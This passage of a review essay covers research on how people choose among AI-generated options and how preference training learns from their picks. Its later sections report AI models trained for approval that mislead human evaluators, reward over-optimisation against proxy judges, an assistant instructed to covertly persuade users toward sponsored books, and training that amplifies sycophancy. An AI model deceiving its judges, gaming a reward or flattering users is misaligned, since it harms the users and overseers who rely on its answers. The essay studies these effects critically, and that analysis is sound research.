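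| Correlation between scores before and after | 24 AI ideas | 19 human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

On these figures, picking the AI idea with the best overall score would have been no better than picking one at random, and picking the most exciting one might have been worse. But with so few ideas, even a correlation of 0.4 could arise by chance, so it is unclear from the data whether the experts had no skill at picking the better ideas or a modest amount.

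The reviews suggest why the early scores were a poor guide. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, and one admitted that the outcome was hard to predict. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. One AI idea required a dataset that did not exist, according to the researcher who needed it. Another had impressed a reviewer because it included plans for ratings from native speakers of several languages, but the person carrying it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money. A reviewer then criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but the AI ideas' scores still show the larger fall when those six are excluded.

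The optimiser's curse may explain some of that fall, but probably not much. It could apply because the agent submitted only the few ideas its ranker scored highest, while each human writer supplied just one. But in the researchers' test, the ranker agreed with the reviewers' scores only 53.3% of the time, so it can hardly have selected for the reviewers' particular mistakes.

Uneven effort is a more serious concern. The experts spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea, which could have favoured the human ideas. However, reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally in both groups. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the results may not apply to other kinds of research.

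### Conflicting answers in a quiz tournament

People did much better in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a May 2026 study of 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. In one part of each game, a team agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions and knew the correct answer to every question.

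The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI answer chosen at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Choosing perfectly between the two AI answers would have given 77.6%, and the teams exceeded this because they sometimes knew an answer that both systems had missed. When a team did not know the answer, it identified the correct AI answer 83.3% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, at least in trivia.

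One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what each team relied on when it changed its answer. The accuracy figures cover 682 revised answers, all from cases where the candidates conflicted and at least one was correct. In 375 of these cases, the two systems gave the same answer, which differed from the team's first one, and the team switched to it. The switch was correct every time. The other 307 break down as follows, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

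| What the team relied on | Choices | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of the subject | 231 | 210 | 90.9% |
| An AI system's explanation | 30 | 25 | 83.3% |
| Nothing apparent (a guess) | 22 | 11 | 50.0% |
| An AI system's reputation | 13 | 9 | 69.2% |
| Confidence scores | 11 | 6 | 54.5% |

The lower rows rest on very few choices, so they cannot support a ranking of explanations, reputation and confidence. (The main text of the paper also gives slightly different figures, such as 92.4% for own knowledge.)

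The top row probably makes expertise look more helpful than it is, because the table leaves out every case in which a team kept its first answer, including those where the team was confident but wrong. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Teams that were confident in a wrong answer passed over a correct AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure.

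Explanations helped, but teams did not always focus on the most useful parts of them. GPT-4o rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and that rating alone predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right. The best single predictor of which explanation a team would choose was whether it contained quotation marks (70% accuracy), followed by its similarity in meaning to the question (66%). The trivia users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment had also preferred plans that resembled the question, although the resemblance did not predict whether a plan would help.

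The study has another weakness besides the teams' freedom to choose their own method. The question writers looked for subjects where people and AI systems have different strengths, which gave the teams more chances to correct the AI than they might have in ordinary work.

### Whether choosing improves on the AI alone

A person can choose correctly most of the time and still do worse than an AI system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two across many kinds of task, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

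Results varied considerably around the average. MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place, reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks and showed more promise in creative ones. According to MIT Sloan, they were also more likely to succeed when people were better at the task than the AI. When people were worse, giving them the final decision tended to lower performance. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) mentions a fake-review detection task in which the AI alone was 73% accurate and adding a person lowered accuracy.

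Suppose an AI system classifies 100 reviews as real or fake and gets 73 right, and a person overrules it on 20 of them. If the system was right about 12 of those 20, she introduces 12 mistakes and corrects 8, so the total falls to 69. To improve the total, she has to overrule the system mainly where it is wrong, and someone who is worse at the task than the system often won't know where that is.

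The quiz teams are an exception to the pattern. They were much less accurate alone than the AI systems, but the teams and systems together were more accurate than either alone. One likely reason is that the questions drew on knowledge the systems lacked. The teams also had two AI answers to compare, so a conflict could warn them that at least one was wrong, which a single recommendation cannot do.

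The search for the meta-analysis stopped in mid-2023, so it provides little evidence about current systems. It also covers many arrangements besides choosing from a menu. If its pattern still holds, a human final decision will tend to add less accuracy as AI systems improve. According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, a more recent review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025) found that people ignore good AI advice more often than they follow bad advice. The quiz teams showed the same tendency. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer and abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

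### When people choose well

Expertise helps when it lets people recognise the right option. A player who knows the composer of an opera can dismiss a wrong name at once. The reviewers of research ideas were also experts, and the 79 who rated the original ideas had published an average of 15 papers each. But the quality of an idea depended partly on the results of experiments that nobody had yet run, which reviewers could not learn by reading. Expertise can also make people stubborn. In the tournament, teams of middling skill best balanced the risk of ignoring good AI answers against the risk of accepting bad ones, while one of the strongest teams ignored too many good ones. The tournament had only nine teams, so this is weak evidence at most.

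Quick feedback probably helps as well. The quiz teams soon learned from the scoring whether a choice had been right. When the two AI systems disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the correct answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since each round had different questions and only the more successful teams reached the knockout rounds at the end.

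To learn to choose better, people also need feedback on the options they reject. A quiz team that chose correctly between two conflicting AI answers learned which system to trust and which to doubt. Users in Balepur and colleagues' study found out within three minutes whether a plan had worked, but never how they would have done with the other plan. They answered questions faster and more accurately as they went on, but this doesn't show that they got better at choosing plans. Getting feedback on a single research idea took about a hundred hours of work. The traveller choosing among three trips to Naples will take only one, so she will never find out whether it was the best.

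People chose most easily when they could check the option itself. One quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. A team that went by confidence would have lost the points, but anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can work out that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. People can't check a plan for finding an answer in this way, because its value depends on what happens when a particular person follows it.

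## Experiments on the chooser's preferences and the display of options

The best plan for a weekend in Naples depends partly on the traveller's taste, whereas the quiz questions had right answers and the research ideas worked or failed regardless of what anyone hoped. The traveller might arrive with a *settled* preference for small hotels by the sea, which her choice then reveals. She might have no preference about hotels until she *forms* one by comparing three of them. Or looking and choosing might *change* her preference from the sea to the old town.

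Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence for all of these. Abstract values such as security are fairly stable, but people often put together narrower preferences on the spot. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when the description gave the chance of surviving, but not when it gave the equivalent chance of dying. A fixed ranking of treatments could not produce that result. Other researchers found that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less, mostly when their preferences were weak to begin with. (Some of this shift can appear without any change of mind, because choosing also brings out small preferences that the first ratings were too coarse to record.)

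Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a single pick, so they have to change the menu or the display and see whether the pick changes too. If the traveller picks the same hotel each time, her preference was probably settled. Even a settled preference may not serve her well, since the plans that people preferred in Balepur and colleagues' experiment were hardly more helpful than the others.

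### Designs near the middle

People can look at a group of objects and quickly judge an average, such as the average size of a dozen circles, without examining each one. Psychologists call this *ensemble perception*. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* applies the idea to the grids of designs that image generators show. Its hypothesis is that viewers form an impression of the average design and tend to prefer designs close to it, especially when the designs vary a lot.

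For each of eight themes, the researchers arranged posters on a scale from very sparse (−3) to very busy (+3) and built two sets of eight. The varied set had one poster from each position and a second one at 0. The similar set had two posters at −1, four at 0 and two at +1. Fifty participants saw every set twice, with the posters in random places on the grid, once to pick the poster they liked most and once to pick the one that best represented the set's style. The researchers counted how often people picked either of two central posters, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

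| Share of picks going to the two central posters | Varied sets | Similar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Liked most | 56% | 34% |
| Most representative | 66% | 38% |

Both differences were statistically significant. People gave much the same reasons for choosing central options as for choosing others, which the researchers take as a sign that the influence is unconscious.

But a settled taste could produce the same pattern. Suppose people dislike very sparse and very busy posters and pick at random among those from −1 to +1. A varied set has four posters in that range, two of them central, so people would pick a central one 50% of the time. A similar set has all eight in that range, but the researchers counted only two as central, so people would pick one of those two 25% of the time. That gap is about as large as the one the researchers found for liking, and it doesn't require anyone to perceive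 an average. The similar sets had two more posters at position 0 that the researchers did not count. If people picked those as often as the counted ones, 68% of their picks in the similar sets were central, which is more than in the varied sets.

The researchers mention two other explanations, that people avoid extremes and that they favour compromises. A stronger test would put the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. The posters were made by hand to control how much they varied, so the result may not apply to real AI output. Still, it suggests that giving people more varied options does not necessarily lead to more varied choices.

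### Order and defaults

When people compare two AI answers side by side, the order seems to matter little. Human raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second answer by 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) tested the effect of order more directly by repeating a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a random order and found that people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred it more than 60% of the time.

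The order of options can affect choices more in longer lists, because few people examine every item. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that with lists of 48 songs, people favoured early positions far more than most AI agents did. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (2025), Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. People's selections were about as unusual and varied when ChatGPT sorted the catalogue as when the order was random. This doesn't rule out an order effect, since people could have picked more items from the top without their selections becoming more ordinary.

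A proposer can also influence people by what it says about each option. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared this with the effect of position. They had 2,012 readers of e-books choose a book to receive, using either a search page or an AI assistant. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". The last column below gives the share of the books participants named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

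| How the system promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant instructed to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing sponsored books first had a small effect at most. Persuasion had a large effect, and labels did not significantly reduce it. Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, so most who had kept a book still kept it.

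Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant produced real conviction. However, most participants in every condition preferred a dollar to their book, so few can have wanted it much. The sponsored books were also selected at random, so participants gave up little by taking one. The results are consistent with people forming a weak preference during the conversation. They don't show that an assistant could talk someone out of a settled preference or into choosing a bad book.

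A *default* is the option someone gets by doing nothing, such as a hotel that an assistant will book unless the traveller objects. Experiments and observational studies have found that more people end up with an option when it is the default. They may not think it worthwhile to look further. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes a game in which players choose among baskets of hidden prizes and lose two points for each look inside. In some rounds the game suggests a basket. A player who expects to gain less than two points from another look is right to stop, and the same reasoning applies to accepting a default. Accepting a default can therefore reflect the effort of looking further as well as a preference for that option.

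Having an AI choose instead would not remove these influences. The paper on nudges found that AI agents are hypersensitive to them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that the order of options significantly affected 13 of 17 models when they chose between closely matched products.

### Decoys

An option that hardly anyone picks can still affect what people choose. Huber, Payne and Puto reported this *decoy effect* in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). SciTechDaily illustrates it with three beers.

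| Beer | Price | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.80 | 50 |
| B | $2.60 | 70 |
| C (decoy) | $1.80 | 40 |

When only A and B are on sale, customers have to weigh A's lower price against B's higher quality. C costs the same as A and is worse, so there is no reason to buy it. B is better than C but costs more. Adding C makes more people choose A. One explanation is that the quality ratings now span 30 points instead of 20, so B's 20-point advantage over A looks smaller.

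Someone with a settled ranking of A and B would not switch between them because C was added. The effect violates a principle called *regularity*, which *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* defines as saying that adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. In an example from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), 21% of people chose the better, more expensive of two paper shredders. When the choice included a third shredder that was worse than the more expensive one in every respect, the share who chose the more expensive one rose to 36.2%.

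Decoys do not always work well. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that the effect typically disappears when people try the product or see one of its qualities in a picture, such as a photograph of a hotel room. In *Attraction to similar options*, people chose the target, the option the decoy was meant to help, 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. Only 7 of the 38 participants clearly responded to decoys, and some of those moved away from the target. These studies did not use AI-generated options, but they suggest that decoys are a bigger risk in a table of prices and scores than in a grid of pictures. A proposer searching for menus that sell a particular hotel could find a decoy by trial and error.

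### What an AI system's recommendations reveal

People can also vary the menu to learn about an AI system. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) imagine someone asking for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The system recommends one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, so it must have misread the request. But if it recommends a dull economics paper, the person cannot tell whether it overlooked better ones or ranks dull papers highly.

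In the model, the system gives one recommendation for every possible menu, a rule economists call a *choice function*. The system first turns the menu *S* into an interpreted menu *I*(*S*), which may leave out options or include ones that do not belong. It then recommends the option in *I*(*S*) that ranks highest in a fixed order. The user sees only the recommendation. Misreadings must satisfy one condition, *monotonicity*, which requires *I*(*S*) to be part of *I*(*T*) whenever *S* is part of *T*. For example, an assistant may be wrong about which hotels are in the old town of Naples, but it must also include any hotel it places there when it considers the whole city.

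Suppose the assistant recommends the Aurora when the traveller asks for hotels in the old town, and the Bella when she asks for hotels anywhere in Naples. It must have considered the Aurora both times, so it ranks the Bella higher. If she knows that the Bella is also in the old town, she has also found a misreading, because the assistant would have recommended the Bella for the old town if it had considered it.

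Now suppose it recommends the Bella among hotels with breakfast, but the Aurora among hotels with breakfast or a pool. By the same reasoning, it ranks the Aurora higher. No single ranking fits both pairs of recommendations, so misreading of the permitted kind cannot explain them. Kops and Tsakas call the condition that rules out such contradictions, including longer cycles through several hotels, *No Shifted Cycles*. They prove that recommendations fit the model exactly when they meet this condition.

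An assistant that meets this condition may still not share the traveller's preferences, even if all its recommendations have matched her wishes, because several rankings may fit the same answers. Kops and Tsakas show that both the ranking and the misreadings can be worked out under a stricter condition, *double monotonicity*, which requires that *I*(*S*) is part of *I*(*T*) only if *S* is part of *T*. The traveller can then test the assistant with menus of one hotel, where ranking cannot affect the recommendation. If the menu contains only a hotel in Naples, Italy, and the assistant recommends one in Naples, Florida, the error must be a misreading. For ten hotels, she would need ten of these menus plus the 45 possible pairs.

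Even a system that meets the stricter condition could consistently mistake each hotel for another. A further condition ensures it reads every menu correctly, but it might still rank hotels by commission. The model also assumes that the same menu always produces the same recommendation, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same request.

### Choices people make and choices agents make for them

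An AI agent can also make the choice itself. Matz and colleagues measured how this affects *distinctiveness* (how much a person's choices differ from popular ones) and *diversity* (how varied that person's choices are).

The first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. In the second study, GPT-5-mini agents chose from the same catalogues of films, books and podcasts as the 348 participants. The personalised agent had a summary of the participant's ChatGPT history. The table gives the differences from people's own choices, in standard deviations.

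| Measure | Facebook: generic | Facebook: personalised | Catalogues: generic | Catalogues: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

(Psychological variety in the Facebook study was how much the typical personalities of the pages' followers differed.)

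Generic agents consistently favoured popular options, very strongly in the second study. The personalised agents in that study chose less popular items than the participants had, which contradicts the simple claim that delegating to AI makes everyone's choices more alike. But people with more unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual selections from their personalised agents. The main exception was agents that had seen the person's own choices in the same field, such as films, but those agents also narrowed the selections more.

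The Facebook comparison is a weak test of whether an agent chooses well, because users already liked both pages in every pair. Neither study let people pick from a shortlist an agent had drawn up, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing they would have undone. All the agents also used models from one company.

### A simulation of shrinking options

Small influences may matter more when they repeat. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) simulates a person who makes 10,000 choices among four actions with the same average reward. The value the person places on each action drifts at random, to represent the influence of the rest of the world. Without an AI system, the person continues to use all four actions.

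The researchers then added a system that recommends whichever action it expects the person to value most. Each recommendation also raises the value of that action slightly, by 1/200 the size of a random push. This makes the system more likely to recommend the same action again, and by the end the person chooses almost nothing else.

Such a small nudge can matter because repeated nudges in one direction add up, while random pushes mostly cancel out. For example, 10,000 random steps of one unit up or down typically move a value by about 100 units, and 10,000 nudges of just 1/200 of a unit in one direction move it by 50.

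The system in the simulation is truthful, knows the person's initial values exactly and has no goal of its own. When it kept using those initial values instead of updating them, the options still shrank, but less. A hard limit on how far the system could shift a value did preserve the options, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions that every recommendation affects the person's values, that these effects add up, and that the person never gets bored or deliberately tries something else. A traveller who has been to Naples three times may want to go somewhere else. The system also recommends only one action, whereas a menu could show the others too, provided training had not already narrowed what the proposer offers.

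It is also debatable whether the simulated person is worse off, because she earns more reward with the AI system than without it. Mitelut and colleagues count the result as a serious loss because they define agency as having valuable options in the future. Someone who cares only about satisfying current preferences could consider it a success.

### Choosing for other people

When one person chooses for many, her choice may reveal only her own preference or her guess at what the others prefer. Asking everyone helps, but it does not determine which option should win. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, who could be colleagues ranking three plans for a weekend together.

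| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

One rule, the Borda count, gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff instead eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares two plans at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the results form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B comes first.

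No rule avoids all such difficulties. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only methods of combining people's rankings that meet three reasonable requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always decide. The first requirement is that the method produce a consistent group ranking whatever people's individual rankings are. The second is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too. The third is that the group's order of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two.

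Preference training has the same problem on a larger scale, because annotators choose for everyone who will use the model. Standard methods assume that their picks all reflect one underlying set of values, apart from noise. If some annotators want a full timetable and others want free afternoons, training combines their preferences in a way that nobody explicitly chose. Conitzer and colleagues argue that the preferences of everyone affected should ideally count. Because it is impossible to ask everyone, they suggest choosing a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives. Somebody else may have to speak for small children and others who cannot easily express their preferences. Developers could also use voting rules that select several answers to reflect the range of opinion, and show users all of them.

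## Experiments on training systems to be chosen

Preference training uses people's past choices to shape the options a system later generates. Experiments have measured how this affects the quality and variety of those options.

### From one pick to the next menu

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes preference training as a repeated cycle in which annotators compare answers from each newly adjusted model. Developers want new comparisons because each model writes differently, and choices between another model's answers are less useful. Meta went through 14 such rounds for its model Llama 2. Developers also collect choices through their products. Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and its developers train on the user's selection.

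A pick only means that one answer seemed better than the others offered. If every plan for Naples is bad, training still reinforces the one that seemed least bad.

To turn picks into scores, reward models usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If plan A has score *a* and plan B has score *b*, the probability that someone picks A is

1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)),

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Suppose plan A has a full timetable and a score of 2, while plan B leaves the afternoons free and has a score of 1. The model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

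A reward model learns its scores from annotators' choices. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, it learns to score A about one point higher. This gap reflects how consistently people prefer A and is weak evidence of how much better A is. Suppose a hotel has a roof terrace and a nightclub next door, and only five of 100 annotators notice the nightclub. If those five choose another hotel and the other 95 choose this one, the model learns to score this one about 2.9 points higher.

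Developers then train the proposer to get high scores, usually with a penalty for diverging from its original behaviour. If the penalty is *w* times the KL divergence, the ideal result multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/*w*) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model originally produces plans with full timetables and plans with free afternoons equally often, full timetables score one point higher, and *w* is 0.25. The odds of a full timetable become exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so 98% of the trained model's plans have one. A menu of three plans would have included both kinds 75% of the time before training, but does so only 5% of the time afterwards. Free afternoons have nearly disappeared, although more than a quarter of the annotators preferred them and no annotator made a mistake.

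### When a higher score means a worse answer

If the argument about marketing worlds is right, pushing harder for options that look good will eventually produce worse ones. Ordinary errors of judgement need not have this effect, since in the earlier model with normally distributed errors the selector's pick kept improving as the menu grew. To tell which is happening, researchers have to increase optimisation pressure in steps and measure true value at each one.

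With human judges, that would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold judge", whose scores counted as true value by definition. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

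The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score for best-of-*n* closely followed

*d* × (α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks when *d* is α/2β and is back at its starting level when *d* is twice that. To see what such a curve implies, take invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

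| Answers the proxy chooses from | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these values, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to the best of 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to the best of 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d* × (α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much pressure different methods apply.

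Gao and colleagues show that ordinary error cannot explain the fall if the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. A higher proxy score then always means a higher expected gold score, reduced by the same factor *b* that Smith and Winkler use to correct estimates. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation reaching answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

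This supplies the step missing from Armstrong's argument, because past the peak, better-looking answers did tend to be worse. The support is limited, though, because a fall from the peak does not by itself show that the proxy's errors were systematic. Kwa and colleagues proved that independent errors with heavy tails can also pull true value back towards the average. The judge was also a small model trained to imitate a larger one, and people may make different mistakes. The experiment counts any mistakes the gold judge shares with people as true value, so it cannot measure their effect. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were not capable enough to manipulate a judge actively, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

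The effect also occurs in training methods that do not use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4 to judge which answers were better. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results from these methods well.

### How far to push

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. Penalising divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues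 warn that this may depend on the settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the point at which developers should stop optimizing against a proxy to the number of comparisons, *M*. A gold judge with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they looked for the *n*, up to 8,192, at which best-of-*n* achieved the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly with √(log *M*).

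That is very slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. In the theoretical model, the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and provide no information about the rest. Training on them can therefore do no better than finding the best of 2*M* draws, and the value of the best draw grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

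The same model implies that optimization should stop when divergence reaches a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the request. For best-of-*n*, *n* can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Optimizing less than this leaves information from the picks unused, and optimizing more risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

The results held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the gold judge's labels. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted the data about as well as its square root, while growth in proportion to *M* fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the rule on human picks. They cite work in which averaging several reward models, or scoring doubtful answers pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation.

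Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes, as the cycle Lambert describes already does. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total movement *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β × *d* × log *k* to the gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, an assumption nobody had checked. New comparisons correct only the proxy's mistakes about what people would pick, so if people overlook the nightclub, their new picks will favour the same hotel.

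### Human judges before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training affects people's ability to judge answers. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, never saw a question twice, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

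The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other used one trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. In the table, wrongful approval is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

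| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general picks | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained, so the drop in accuracy was not due to a few gullible people. It was not due to less effort either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead, correctness did improve, and the model's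 wrong answers misled people far less often.

Training for approval raised approval and left quality almost unchanged, which, taken at face value, is the closest thing to a marketing world that anyone has measured with human judges. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the training set-up that probably inflated the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model received them. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could not have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

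Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general picks. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and removed them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming task had milder flaws, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect there.

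Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long source either. This reply defends the experiment as a study of judges who cannot check the answer, but not the original claim that the effect arises under standard training, since a developer who noticed that the reward model was not given most of the passage would fix the problem.

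The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Training for approval seems to improve answers when the model can learn to be right and the judge can tell whether it is. When the model can't learn this and the judge can't tell, approval can still rise, and people become worse at spotting wrong answers. A traveller reading about a hotel she has never visited is closer to the second situation, at least for anything that neither the assistant nor its trainers could verify.

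### Agreement with the user

Judges also share some mistakes, and collecting more picks does not average these out. The best-known is a preference for answers that agree with the user's stated views, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs. Optimising against reward models sometimes made answers less truthful and more agreeable.

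Even a weak preference can have a large effect. Suppose agreement is worth 0.2 points, so that people choosing between two equally good answers pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. If the original model agrees with users half the time, the formula for the ideal result of training gives 69% agreement when *w* is 0.25 and 98% when *w* is 0.05. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out more general conditions under which a bias in the comparisons changes the trained model's behaviour.

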